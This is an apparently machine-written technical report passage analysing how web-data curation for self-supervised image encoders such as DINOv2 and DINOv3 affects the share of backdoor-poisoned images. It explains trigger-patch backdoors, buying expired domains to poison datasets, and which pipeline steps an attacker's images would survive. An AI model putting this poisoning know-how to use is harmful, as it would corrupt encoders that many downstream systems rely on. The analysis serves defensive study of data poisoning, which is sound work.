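# How seed-set retrieval and cluster-balanced sampling affect poisoned images in self-supervised training data

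## Self-supervised encoders, poisoned images and the selection of web data

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which other programs use in place of the pixels. Self-supervised learning trains such a network on images without labels or captions. Meta's DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) and its successor DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) made the method prominent.

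Self-supervised training needs no labels, so engineers can collect images from the web by the billion. From this unselected collection, the pool, they keep a much smaller part for training, the corpus. An outsider can put doctored images, called poisons, on the web, hoping that some will enter the pool and damage the encoder. Engineers select images to improve the encoder, not to stop poisons, but the selection still affects which poisons reach the corpus. It may remove them, keep them at the same rate as ordinary images, or keep them at a higher rate.

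### Learning from two views of one image

The most common way to train a self-supervised encoder is to make two altered versions (views) of each photograph by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and to train the network to give similar outputs for both. A crop of a dog's head and a crop of its back share few pixels, so the network does best by responding to what the crops have in common, which is often the kind of animal.

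A network that gives the same output for every image matches all pairs perfectly but is useless, a failure called collapse. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) describes the common remedy as an extra term in the training objective that spreads the outputs over as much space as possible. Methods differ mostly in how they prevent collapse, as *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) also notes. Some push the outputs for different photographs apart, some remove correlations between the output numbers, and some run the two views through two slightly different networks.

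DINOv2 gives different crops of the same image to two networks, a student and a teacher. Each network turns its crop into scores over many thousands of learned reference points (prototypes). The loss, −Σ p_t log p_s, is small when the student's scores p_s agree with the teacher's scores p_t. Training updates the student directly, while the teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. Another step spreads each batch of images evenly over the prototypes, so that they cannot all be assigned to the same one. DINOv3 uses the same scheme.

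### Embeddings, cosine similarity and k-means

The list of numbers that comes out is the image's embedding. It has 1,536 entries in DINOv2's largest model and 4,096 in DINOv3's. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. A good encoder gives photographs of two different Rottweilers vectors with a high cosine similarity, and gives photographs of a Rottweiler and a teapot vectors with a low one.

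Many users freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier on its embeddings of a small labelled set. Siméoni and colleagues present the use of one frozen encoder for many tasks as a main attraction of DINOv3. Image encoders also process the visual input of multimodal language models (*BackdoorIDS*, 2026). A fault in one encoder can therefore affect many systems built on it.

Engineers also use embeddings to select web images. They cannot use the encoder they are about to train, so they compute the embeddings with an older one, called the curation encoder. For DINOv3, this was DINOv2. During selection, whether a poisoned image counts as near an ordinary one therefore depends on how the curation encoder embeds them.

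K-means is the standard way to group embeddings. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the sum of squared distances between the embeddings and their nearest centres.

K-means minimises the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres, so crowded regions weigh heavily. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with 5,000 points on a line between 0.9 and 1.1, two points at 2 and two at 3. A person would put three centres at 1, 2 and 3, but k-means splits the 5,000 points between two centres and groups the other four together, because this cuts the sum to about a third. The same happened with real web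 images, where 300 of 10,000 clusters showed websites. Taking equally many images from every k-means cluster would therefore still favour common subjects, so Vo and colleagues cluster the cluster centres again, over several levels.

### A patch on the Rottweilers

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple backdoor. The attacker picks a target category, say Rottweilers, and pastes the same small coloured square, the trigger, onto a number of Rottweiler photographs. An engineer unknowingly trains an encoder on these photographs along with many clean ones, then trains a classifier on the embeddings of clean, labelled images. The classifier works normally on ordinary photographs, but when the square is pasted onto a picture of something else, it tends to label the picture "Rottweiler".

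Saha and colleagues tried this on 100 categories of ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark of labelled photographs. They poisoned about 650 images, which were half of the Rottweilers and 0.5% of the training set. With an encoder trained using BYOL, a method that matches two views of each image, the classifier mistook 966 patched test images for Rottweilers, compared with 32 when the encoder was trained on clean data.

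The poisoned images in this attack really do show Rottweilers, so no label is false. Saha and colleagues suggest that because the square looks the same in every crop, detecting it is an easy way for the encoder to make two views agree. Since the square only appears beside Rottweilers, they suggest, the encoder comes to treat it as part of what a Rottweiler looks like. In a controlled test, the attack failed when only one of the two views contained the square, which fits this explanation, but they still call it a hypothesis. They also found that older training tasks without view matching, such as guessing how far someone has rotated an image, resisted the attack. However, those tasks gave much poorer classifiers in the first place, which confounds the comparison.

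In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis distinguish targeted poisoning, which aims to make a model misread one particular image, from backdoors, which work on any image that carries a trigger. They attacked encoders that learn from images with captions. In a backdoored encoder, the embeddings of pairs of images with the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. Attackers have since moved towards triggers that a viewer cannot see, according to the short history in *The Platonic Defense* (2026).

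*DEFUSE* (2026) treats an attacker who controls the training itself separately from one who poisons the data. The selection of web data does not affect attacks that control the training. The data-poisoning attacker can only add images to the unlabelled set, and knows that the engineers use self-supervised learning but nothing more about the training.

### How outsiders reach the pool

Saha and colleagues consider an attacker who posts poisoned images on public websites and waits for someone to collect them. Inspecting a billion images by hand takes about as much work as labelling them, so nobody does it. The DINOv3 pool consists of images from public Instagram posts, which anyone with an account can make. Instagram moderates posts for harmful content, but its moderators presumably don't look for a coloured square in the corner of a dog photograph.

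An attacker who posts poisoned images online and waits cannot be sure that a dataset will include them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a more reliable method. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

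Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains, returned an error to every image request and counted the requests, without poisoning any data. They also looked for signs that someone else had already poisoned the datasets. In the three-million-image CC3M dataset, the only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who showed advertisements, and they found nothing malicious in a sample of domains from LAION-400M. Those checks date from around 2022, so they are weak evidence about the years since.

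DINOv2's pool is not a public list of this kind, but its engineers took image addresses from a public archive of crawled web pages and downloaded the pictures afterwards, which seems to leave a similar gap.

### Why engineers select

Web pools are long-tailed, meaning a few subjects fill much of the pool while most turn up rarely. Vo and colleagues tested the effect of this by resampling ImageNet so that category sizes followed a power law, then training an encoder on each version. Classification accuracy was 82.7% with the original, 74.2% with an exponent of 1 and 57.0% with an exponent of 2. Some of that loss may come from having few distinct images in the small categories.

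Assran and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They kept every image's overall chance of use the same and changed only the make-up of the batches, which drew on 960 categories in one condition and as few as two in the other. ImageNet accuracy dropped by 17.7 points for two of the methods that spread their outputs, but by 0.1 points for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of an image and never compare images with each other. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the spreading term, which in effect favors groups of equal size, while real subjects vary in size. They did not test DINOv2, but its step for evening out batches comes from SwAV, a method in which they find this preference strictest.

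Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (*Divide and Contrast*, 2021) had already called the performance lost by training on less curated photographs the "curation gap", and the gap remains. Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (*Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, 2026) still start from encoders whose embeddings are sparse where the training data are sparse, and they generate extra images to fill those regions.

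Oquab and colleagues trained one model on 142 million images drawn at random from their pool and another on 142 million selected images. Selection raised accuracy from 68.0% to 82.3% on iNaturalist 2018, a test of plant and animal species, and from 83.3% to 85.8% on ImageNet, but the random images did slightly better on one test of labelling every pixel. In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, a retrieval score for Paris landmarks rose from 63.3 with raw data to 85.9 with their mixture. The mixture also includes ready-made datasets, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to selection. Gains of this size give engineers good reason to keep selecting data, however selection affects poisoned images.

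### Survival rate and enrichment factor

Let the pool hold N images, P of them poisons. Let the corpus hold n images from the pool, p of them poisons. (Trusted images that the engineers add from elsewhere stay out of this count.) The survival rate of a group is the fraction of it that reaches the corpus, so it is p/P for the poisons and n/N for the pool as a whole. The enrichment factor E is the poisons' share of the corpus divided by their share of the pool:

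E = (p/n) / (P/N) = (p/P) / (n/N)

The second form rearranges the first to show that the enrichment factor is the poisons' survival rate divided by the pool's overall survival rate. Selection increases the poisons' share of the data if the factor is above 1 and reduces it if the factor is below 1.

A pool of one million images might contain 100 poisons, a share of 0.01%, and have a corpus of 100,000 selected from it. If ten poisons survive, their share is still 0.01% and E is 1, even though selection removed 90 of them. If two survive, E is 0.2. If all 100 survive, their share is 0.1% and E is 10.

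It cannot go higher than that. As long as no image enters the corpus twice, p is at most P, the poisons' survival rate is at most 1, and so

E ≤ N/n

Selection can multiply the poisoned share of images by at most the pool size divided by the corpus size. For the part of DINOv3's data that comes from balanced clusters, engineers chose 1,689 million images out of about 17 billion, so the maximum is about 10. This figure is calculated from published sizes, not measured in an attack. If selection multiplies the poisoned share by E, an attacker who wants a share f of the corpus needs a share f/E of the pool, which here is at least about a tenth of f.

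The sampling rule of Vo and colleagues meets the condition about repeats, because it takes every image in a small cluster but uses no image twice. The condition does not hold for training as a whole. DINOv3 draws 10% of its training batches from the roughly 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, so those images are repeated far more often than any web image. Repeating trusted images dilutes the poisons, but if engineers repeated data that contained poisons, the poisons' share of training could exceed the ceiling.

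Published pipelines select in two main ways. In the first, engineers take a trusted seed dataset such as ImageNet and fetch the pool images that lie closest to the seed images. In the other, they cluster the pool and draw about equally from each cluster. The enrichment factor then depends on where the poisons lie:

- Does seed retrieval drop poisons that lie far from every seed image? If no search from a seed image reaches them, their survival rate is zero, however many there are.
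- Does it favour poisons that lie near a seed category? ImageNet contains Rottweilers, and a search for more pictures like them may well return Rottweilers with a square pasted on, unless the square moves their embeddings far away.
- Does a tight cluster of poisons gain share through balanced sampling? If the shared trigger gathers the poisons into a small cluster of their own, the sampler may keep all of them and E reaches its ceiling, whereas poisons scattered through a large cluster of ordinary dog pictures would thin out along with their neighbours.

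## How published pipelines choose images from the web

Whether a web image ends up in an encoder's training data depends on how the engineers collect images, which ones they discard as copies, which encoder they use to compare the rest, and how many images they keep around each seed or in each cluster. Papers published since 2023 give most of these rules and their numerical settings. When a paper omits a number, some question about poisoned images usually remains unanswered.

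### DINOv2: from 1.2 billion images to 744 million

To build the DINOv2 image pool, Oquab and colleagues collected the URL from every image tag in their web archive, dropped those on unsafe or restricted domains and downloaded the rest. They then removed duplicate images by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the pixels), filtered out sexual content and blurred identifiable faces. They report 1.2 billion unique images in the main text and 1.3 billion in the appendix.

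A hash can miss a copy that someone has cropped, recoloured or compressed. Oquab and colleagues therefore ran every image through a separate copy-detection network, which gives edited versions of the same picture similar embeddings. For each image they looked up the 64 nearest neighbours and kept only the links with a cosine similarity above 0.6. They grouped images connected by a chain of links and kept one image from each group, which left 1.1 billion images. Two pictures in the same group may not resemble each other, because a chain of other images can connect them. Oquab and colleagues do not state which member of a group they keep, so if a doctored copy of a picture and the original fall into one group, either may be the one kept.

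In a second pass, the engineers compared the pool with the benchmark datasets, because training an encoder on test images inflates its scores. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.45 to catch looser resemblances and discarded every group that contained a benchmark image. This left 744 million images.

Oquab and colleagues describe this deduplication step in two ways. In the main text, they write that they removed near-duplicates of images in the test or validation set of any benchmark they used. In the appendix, the reference images come from both the training and test splits of the evaluation datasets. The difference matters because ImageNet's training photographs are also seed images. If the appendix is correct, a web copy of an ImageNet training photograph is removed from the pool before retrieval begins. If the main text is correct, the copy stays and would probably rank first among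 the seed's neighbours, because the two are almost identical. If someone pasted a patch onto a well-known ImageNet photograph and put it back online, the pipeline would therefore probably retrieve it under the main text's description but remove it under the appendix's.

The second pass also removed an oddly large number of images, about 356 million, or a third of what the first pass had left. The seed datasets hold about 19 million images in total. If the reference set was about that size, each reference image removed nearly 19 web images on average, all of them different enough from one another to have survived the first pass. Straight copies cannot easily account for that. More likely, the low threshold linked many merely similar images into long chains, and a single benchmark image in a chain was enough to remove all of it. This is an inference from the published counts, since Oquab and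 colleagues do not report the sizes of the groups.

### Retrieval around the seed datasets

If the Rottweiler photograph has passed the earlier steps, the curation encoder computes its embedding. DINOv2 used a ViT-H/16, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet-22k without labels. A vision transformer is a network that splits an image into square patches, in this case 16 pixels wide. ImageNet-22k has 14.2 million photographs in about 22,000 categories, while the smaller version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 categories.

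For seed datasets with more than a million images, Oquab and colleagues used sample-based retrieval, which keeps the k pool images with the highest cosine similarity to each seed image. They set k to 4 for ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks v2, and to 32 for ImageNet-1k because they wanted its retrievals to be a core part of the corpus.

The rule sets no minimum similarity, so a seed image with few similar images in the pool still retrieves its four nearest neighbours, however distant. A web image is selected only if it is among the nearest neighbours of at least one seed image. ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 training photographs of Rottweilers, so at k = 32 they can retrieve at most 41,600 images, and the breeder's photograph competes for those places with every other Rottweiler photograph in the pool.

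The ranking is approximate because the engineers compressed the embeddings and used an index to search only part of the pool for each query. This let them finish all the processing in less than two days on 160 graphics processors, but a search can occasionally miss a true nearest neighbour.

Retrieving four images per seed image would bring in too few for the smaller seed datasets, so Oquab and colleagues used cluster-based retrieval for these. They divided the pool into 100,000 clusters with k-means. From each cluster containing at least four images from the seed dataset, they picked 10,000 pool images, and they picked none from the other clusters. They capped the total for each dataset at one million so that no small dataset would dominate.

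These rows come from the table in which Oquab and colleagues list the contents of the corpus:

| Seed dataset | Seed images | Rule | Retrieved | In the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | 14,197,086 | included as is | – | 14,197,086 |
| ImageNet-22k | 14,197,086 | 4 nearest | 56,788,344 | 56,788,344 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 | 32 nearest | 40,997,344 | 40,997,344 |
| Google Landmarks v2 | 1,580,470 | 4 nearest | 6,321,880 | 6,321,880 |
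| Flowers-102 | 1,020 | clusters | 1,060,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | clusters | 2,750,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pascal VOC 2012 | 1,464 | clusters | 10,140,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Met (artworks) | 397,121 | clusters | 62,860,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AmsterTime, old photographs | 1,231 | clusters | 830,000 | 830,000 |
| Whole corpus, 27 rows | | | | 142,109,386 |

Across all 27 rows, sample-based retrieval supplies 73% of the corpus, cluster-based retrieval 15%, and datasets included unchanged 12%. ImageNet and the web images retrieved with its photographs make up 79%. The cluster-based part is small, but a single seed image can add many web images to it. The 1,020 flower photographs brought in a million web images, or 980 each, compared with four for each ImageNet-22k photograph.

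The counts for sample-based retrieval are exactly k times the number of seed images, which is surprising because two seeds can easily share a neighbour (a collision). Oquab and colleagues chose k = 4 to limit collisions. They write that retrieval still looked good to the eye at much larger values of k, but that collisions became more common. Some collisions are close to certain. Almost all of ImageNet-1k comes from ImageNet-22k, so most of its photographs served as queries twice, once at k = 4 and once at k = 32, and the four nearest images in the first search are also among the 32 nearest in the second. This overlap alone would give about 5 million repeats, yet the corpus total includes both rows in full. Oquab and colleagues do not explain whether the corpus holds some web images more than once or whether they skipped images already taken and used the next nearest. If repeats remained,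 an image retrieved by several seeds counts more than once in training, and N/n is no longer a strict ceiling on the enrichment factor.

The cluster-based counts have a similar problem. All are multiples of 10,000, as if each cluster had supplied its full quota. But 744 million images in 100,000 clusters is an average of 7,440 per cluster, so a cluster of average size could not supply 10,000 different images. The engineers may have clustered the larger pool before removing copies, or they may have calculated the counts by multiplying the number of clusters by 10,000 without checking cluster sizes. The Pascal VOC 2012 row cannot be right as it stands, because its count implies 1,014 clusters with at least four seed images each. That requires at least 4,056 seed images, but the table lists 1,464. The engineers probably used the larger, augmented version of that dataset and printed the size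 of the ordinary one.

The limit can shrink a dataset drastically. For the Met collection, it left one million of nearly 63 million images. Oquab and colleagues don't state how they chose them. A random draw would give each candidate a 1.6% chance of selection, while a rule that prefers the images closest to the seeds would heavily favour some candidates. They also didn't publish the list of selected images, so outsiders can check the corpus, LVD-142M, only through its published totals.

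If every retrieved image were distinct, retrieval would have selected about 125 million of the 744 million web images in the pool, or 17%. An outsider's image could then be at most about six times as likely to be retrieved as the average image in the pool.

### Clustering without seeds

Retrieval limits the corpus to images similar to those in the seed datasets. Vo and colleagues objected that queries from particular datasets may miss much of what is on the web, so they set out to balance a pool without seed images. Several of them had worked on DINOv2, and they started from nearly the same pool of 1.2 billion images from crawled pages, which copy detection reduced to 743 million. They added one filter that Oquab and colleagues do not mention, discarding images whose shorter side is under 112 or over 512 pixels. They also report removing copies of the test sets, which matches the main text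 of the DINOv2 paper but not its appendix.

Vo and colleagues used a ViT-L, a smaller transformer, as their curation encoder. They had trained it on ImageNet-1k, so ImageNet still influences the selection through what the encoder has learned to tell apart. An encoder trained on the raw pool gave a worse corpus, and one trained on ImageNet-22k gave a somewhat better one. They kept the ImageNet-1k encoder because they wanted as little manual work in the pipeline as possible.

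Plain k-means spends most of its centres on crowded regions, so Vo and colleagues build several levels of clusters from the bottom up:

1. Run k-means on the embeddings of all pool images. This gives the first level, with the finest clusters.
2. Run k-means on the centres of those clusters, with a smaller number of clusters.
3. Resample this new level. From each cluster, take the few members closest to its centre, run k-means on only these, and then assign all the level's inputs to the new centres. Do this ten times.
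4. Use the resulting centres as the input of the next level, and repeat until the top.

The resampling in step 3 takes the same small number of members from a crowded cluster as from a sparse one, so the next round of k-means starts from a flatter distribution. The procedure also allows resampling at the first level, but Vo and colleagues left it out there because each round takes a lot of computation with hundreds of millions of images. In their main run, the four levels have 10 million, 500,000, 50,000 and 10,000 clusters. They start k-means with k-means++, which spreads out the initial centres, because a purely random start tends to put most of them in the crowded regions.

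The theoretical argument rests on a result of the mathematician Paul Zador. If the data have density p in d dimensions, the centres of a k-means clustering with very many clusters have a density proportional to

p^(d/(d+2))

The exponent is below 1, so the centres are spread a little more evenly than the data. Vo and colleagues prove that raising a density to any power between 0 and 1, and rescaling it, brings it closer to the uniform distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence, unless it is already uniform. After T levels the exponent becomes (d/(d+2))^T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, and a density raised to the power zero is uniform.

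How quickly this happens depends on d. A ViT-L embedding has 1,024 entries, which makes the exponent for one run of k-means 0.998. Vo and colleagues count 31 runs in a four-level hierarchy with resampling. If each run flattened the density according to Zador's formula, a region 1,000 times as dense as another would still get roughly 670 times as many centres at the end. If the embeddings effectively varied in only ten dimensions, the two regions would get almost equal numbers. Real embeddings probably lie somewhere in between, since images do not fill all 1,024 dimensions. The formula is also exact only in the limit of very many clusters, so how evenly the method treats common and rare subjects in practice has to be measured on real images.

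### How balanced sampling sets the cap

With the clusters in place, the engineers decide how many images they want and divide that number among the clusters. Let N be the target size and s_j the number of images in cluster j. Vo and colleagues look for one number n, the cap, and take n images from every cluster that has that many. From a smaller cluster they take everything, without repeating images to make up the difference. Cluster j thus contributes min(n, s_j) images, and the cap is the whole number n that minimises

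|N − Σ_j min(n, s_j)|

The sum never falls as n rises, so a binary search between 0 and N finds the right value quickly.

An equal split of 200 images across three clusters of 900, 80 and 20 would take about 67 from each, but the smallest cluster has only 20, so the sampler takes more from the other two. Capping each cluster at 100 gives 100, 80 and 20 images, which add up to 200. The sampler keeps the two small clusters whole and one in nine images from the large one. A random draw of 200 images would take 180, 16 and 4 on average.

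Vo and colleagues use the term flat sampling for applying the cap only to the top-level clusters and drawing at random from all the images beneath each one. Their default is to work down the hierarchy, with a new cap at every step. Suppose the cluster of 900 divides into smaller clusters of 700, 190 and 10. Its share of 100 images becomes the target for these three, which gives a cap of 45, because 45 + 45 + 10 = 100. The sampler keeps all ten images of the smallest cluster, 24% of the middle one and 6% of the largest. Flat sampling would have kept about one of the ten. Working from the top down therefore keeps a much larger share of a small, distinct group inside a big subject, whether the group is an unusual breed of dog or a set of poisoned images.

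At the lowest level, the sampler has to choose individual images from each cluster. Vo and colleagues tried drawing at random, taking the images closest to the cluster centre, and taking those furthest away. They settled on random draws, which produced the encoder that scored best on most tests. Images closest to the centre came a close second, and those furthest away did much worse.

The usual target in the main run was 100 million images, or 10,000 for each of the 10,000 top clusters if all were large enough. Dividing that quota down the levels gives 2,000, then 200, and finally 10 images for each of the 10 million bottom clusters, which average 74 images. The Rottweiler photograph would have about a one in seven chance of being selected from an average cluster. If it had few images around it at every level of the hierarchy, it would certainly be selected. These estimates use averages from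 the published settings. Vo and colleagues do not report the caps the search found for the main run or how many clusters it took whole, which would show how often small groups survive intact. Their code is public, so others can run the same rules on their own pool of images.

### DINOv3: 17 billion images, three sources

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues used both seed-set retrieval and cluster-balanced sampling. The breeder's photograph would now have to be in a public Instagram post to enter their pool of about 17 billion images, all of which had passed the platform's moderation. They built the training data in three parts from this pool and existing datasets.

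The first part uses the method of Vo and colleagues with five levels instead of four, on embeddings from DINOv2. The cluster counts are published, and dividing each by the next gives the average sizes:

| Level | Clusters, Vo and colleagues | Average members | Clusters, Siméoni and colleagues | Average members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 10 million | 74 images | 200 million | 85 images |
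| 2 | 500,000 | 20 clusters | 8 million | 25 clusters |
| 3 | 50,000 | 10 clusters | 800,000 | 10 clusters |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5 clusters | 100,000 | 8 clusters |
| 5 | – | – | 25,000 | 4 clusters |

Vo and colleagues report an average of 50 for their second level, but 10 million divided by 500,000 is 20. The pool is 23 times as large as theirs, but the number of clusters has grown with it, so the finest clusters are about the same size as theirs. Balanced sampling selected 1,689 million images, or about 8 from each of the finest clusters and 68,000 from each of the coarsest.

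The second part comes from retrieval. Siméoni and colleagues write that they fetched images similar to those in selected seed datasets with a procedure like that of DINOv2. Their section on the data doesn't list the seed datasets or give the value of k, the number of clusters or the total size of this part. Retrieval is the more interesting route into the corpus for an attacker who aims at a seed category, but it has the fewest published details.

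The third part consists of public datasets that the engineers included unchanged, among them ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and Mapillary Street-level Sequences, a collection of street scenes. The data section does not mention copy detection, though the engineers may have done it and found it too routine to describe. If they skipped it, a hundred near-identical posts would count as a hundred images in the clustering. Their embeddings would also be nearly identical, so they could well fill one of the finest clusters by themselves.

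The three parts do not contribute to training in proportion to their size. One batch in ten comes from ImageNet-1k alone, and the others mix images from all the remaining components at fixed ratios, which Siméoni and colleagues do not publish. The first phase ran for a million steps with 4,096 images each, or about 4.1 billion draws. ImageNet-1k gets 410 million of them, so each of its photographs comes up about 320 times. If the other 3.7 billion draws all went to the balanced part, each of its images would come up 2.2 times, but the other components take some of those draws, so the real figure is lower.

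Siméoni and colleagues use the name LVD-1689M in their text for the images from balanced sampling alone, but in their comparison of datasets they use it for the whole mixture. Later papers that give a single size for DINOv3's data, usually 1,689 million images, leave out the retrieved ones.

Siméoni and colleagues do not mention which size of DINOv2 model they used to help select the training data for DINOv3. Whichever it was, its own training data had been selected with help from an encoder trained on ImageNet-22k. Each encoder is used to measure image similarity when selecting training data for the next, so a fault in one could affect the selection for its successor.

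### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

The DINOv2 recipe is still in use. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) describes LingBot-Vision, an encoder from the company Robbyant that learns in particular to locate object boundaries. The team retrieved about 143 million images from about 2 billion web images, using a small DINOv2 model as the curation encoder. Like Oquab and colleagues, they used nearest neighbours for the large seed datasets and clusters for the small ones. The seeds include ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k, Google Landmarks v2, Mapillary and twenty other datasets. They also added the large seed datasets unchanged, which contributed another 17.5 million images and brought the total to 160.75 million. By that count 89% of the corpus comes from retrieval, though the paper reports about five sixths.

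Fu and colleagues draw every image in the corpus with equal probability, so ImageNet-1k makes up 0.8% of what the encoder trains on, compared with the 10% that DINOv3 reserves for it. Trusted images are therefore repeated much less and do less to dilute the images from the web. Fu and colleagues also write that they left out the clustering that DINOv2 used to rebalance its subjects. They do use clusters for small seed datasets, so they may mean that they left out the fixed quotas for clusters and datasets. In describing their data, they give no value for k, number of clusters or threshold for removing copies, and they say only that the pool is in-house.

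Huang, Hu and colleagues also used balanced sampling in *IronViT* (September 2026), which describes an encoder from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. They trained the encoder by distillation, teaching it to reproduce the outputs of several existing encoders, so their corpus is not strictly one for self-supervised training. However, they built it with the same tools as the earlier pipelines, and they describe a step that those pipelines lack.

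The pipeline began with 85.5 million images, which quality filters and a hash comparison reduced to 79 million. It grouped these into 20,000 clusters using embeddings from CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. Within each cluster, it sorted the images by distance from the centre, outermost first, and removed any image whose cosine similarity to an earlier image in the list exceeded 0.85, even if that earlier image had already been removed. This rule always keeps the outermost image and reduces a dense group of similar images to a few. It left 64 million images, from which balanced sampling over three levels of 20,000, 5,000 and 1,000 clusters chose 40 million.

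Balanced sampling takes every image in a small cluster, but pruning happens first, so a small cluster of very similar images has already been thinned out. The copy detection of DINOv2 and of Vo and colleagues also comes before clustering, but it is meant to find copies of a single picture, whereas the CLIP comparison also catches different pictures with much the same content. The threshold of 0.85 cannot be compared with DINOv2's 0.6 and 0.45, because it applies to embeddings from CLIP and those apply to embeddings from the copy-detection network.

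Huang and colleagues also use much coarser clusters. Their finest clusters average about 3,200 images, compared with 74 and 85 in the two Meta pipelines, so a few dozen unusual images are less likely to form their own cluster. Because they keep 40 million of 64 million images, balanced sampling can raise a group's share by at most a factor of 1.6. Their cap differs slightly from the original in that they take the largest quota that does not exceed the budget, then assign the remaining places one at a time to clusters that still have images.

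Huang and colleagues also retrieve images around seeds for a second corpus, which they use later in training. Unlike DINOv2's, their retrieval sets a minimum similarity. They cluster the seed images of each subject area and take the image nearest to each centre as an anchor. A candidate must be similar enough to one of these anchors and to one of 59 short text descriptions of the subject areas. There is no fixed k, so the number of images retrieved depends on how many pass both tests. It was 1.487 million, or 3% of a corpus of 46.4 million. Huang and colleagues set the two thresholds from the distribution of scores but do not report their values or the size of the outside collection they searched.

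The cap formula has also been used outside image datasets. Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) used it for *MarineSet* when selecting 3,000 hours from 41 years of underwater sound recordings. Part of the selection relied on ship-tracking data. The rest followed the rules of Vo and colleagues with four levels, except that the final step took the recordings closest to each centre, where Vo and colleagues preferred a random draw. In an image pipeline, this change would select poisons near the middle of a cluster ahead of those farther out.

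Some large encoders are trained on images selected without image embeddings. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the DINOv2 method to train a family of models called Web-DINO on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a web dataset of images with captions. They ignored the captions, retrieved no neighbours of seed images and built no clusters. Their largest model has 7 billion parameters, about as many as DINOv3. It saw each image once in the standard run and about four times in the longest run, which used 8 billion samples. Fan and colleagues note that DINOv2's training data is more similar to the classic vision benchmarks than theirs is. This is to be expected, because many of those benchmarks were among DINOv2's seeds.

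Web-DINO still trains on filtered web data, because MetaCLIP had already selected the images by their captions. MetaCLIP kept image-text pairs whose text contains an entry from a long list of words and phrases, and it limited how many pairs a common entry could contribute. This limit resembles a cap on cluster size, but it applies to words and phrases instead of clusters. The filter ignores what a picture shows and how close it is to ImageNet, so an attacker can get a poisoned photograph in by writing a caption that mentions something on the list.

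## Which poisons seed-set retrieval would keep

Seed-set retrieval keeps a fixed number of web images, and an image is kept if it is closer to some seed photograph than competing images are. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, list DINOv2's retrieval among three widely used pipelines that are vulnerable to poisoning because they take in unvetted web images. They test a detector for poisons in the finished dataset but do not count how many poisons retrieval would keep. The survival rates below are estimates calculated from the published retrieval rules under stated assumptions, not measurements from an attack.

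### A ranking with no distance limit

In sample-based retrieval, a pool image x reaches the corpus if there is at least one seed image s for which

(number of pool images y with cos(s, y) > cos(s, x)) < k

With k = 4, retrieval keeps an image whose cosine similarity to a seed is only 0.3 if three or fewer images are more similar to that seed. It leaves out an image with similarity 0.9 if every seed near it has four images at 0.91.

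Seed-set retrieval kept at most 17% of DINOv2's pool, so it filters out most poisons that lie far from the seeds. If an attacker posts pictures of random noise, any seed photograph of a dog, a church or a flower will have thousands of closer matches. None of the noise is retrieved, even if the attacker posts a million pictures. A random draw of the same size would include up to about one in six of them.

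The filter fails for seeds with few close matches, because retrieval still returns the full number of images for each. Common subjects will have enough close matches, but ImageNet-22k covers about 22,000 categories, some of them obscure, and even a common category contains odd photographs. If I guess that one in a thousand of its 14.2 million photographs has too few close matches, up to 57,000 of the retrieved images, or 0.05%, would be poor matches. This is more likely to happen to a seed at k = 32, because it needs 32 good matches.

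A distant poison gets such a place only if it is closer to the seed than all the other distant images, so any particular one has a very small chance. The protection comes from having many images close to the seeds. Engineers who apply the same rule to a pool of a million images would have about 1/744 as many close matches per seed as DINOv2 had, so their lists would include much less similar images. Setting a minimum similarity, as Huang and colleagues did for IronViT, would remove this weakness.

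The order of the steps in DINOv2 may also have caused retrieval to return images less similar to the seeds. If copy detection removed web copies of ImageNet's training photographs before retrieval, as the appendix states, the closest matches of many seeds were no longer available.

### A hundred poisons among 100,000 Rottweilers

A poison that shows the target category lies among the images the seeds are meant to retrieve. Suppose the pool holds 100,000 photographs that the curation encoder rates as similar to ImageNet's 1,300 Rottweilers, and 100 of them are poisons that the encoder cannot distinguish from the rest. The 100,000 is an invented figure, because nobody has published a count of Rottweilers in the pool.

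At k = 32, the 1,300 seeds retrieve 1,300 × 32 = 41,600 photographs, counting duplicates. If there are no duplicates, retrieval keeps 41,600 of the 100,000 photographs, a survival rate of 42%, including about 42 of the poisons. If half are duplicates, it keeps 20,800 and the rate is 21%. At k = 4, the seeds retrieve 5,200 photographs, and the rate is about 5% if there are no duplicates.

Half is a guess too, but probability gives a starting point for the number of collisions. If each seed picked its 32 photographs at random from the 100,000, a given photograph would escape all 1,300 lists with probability

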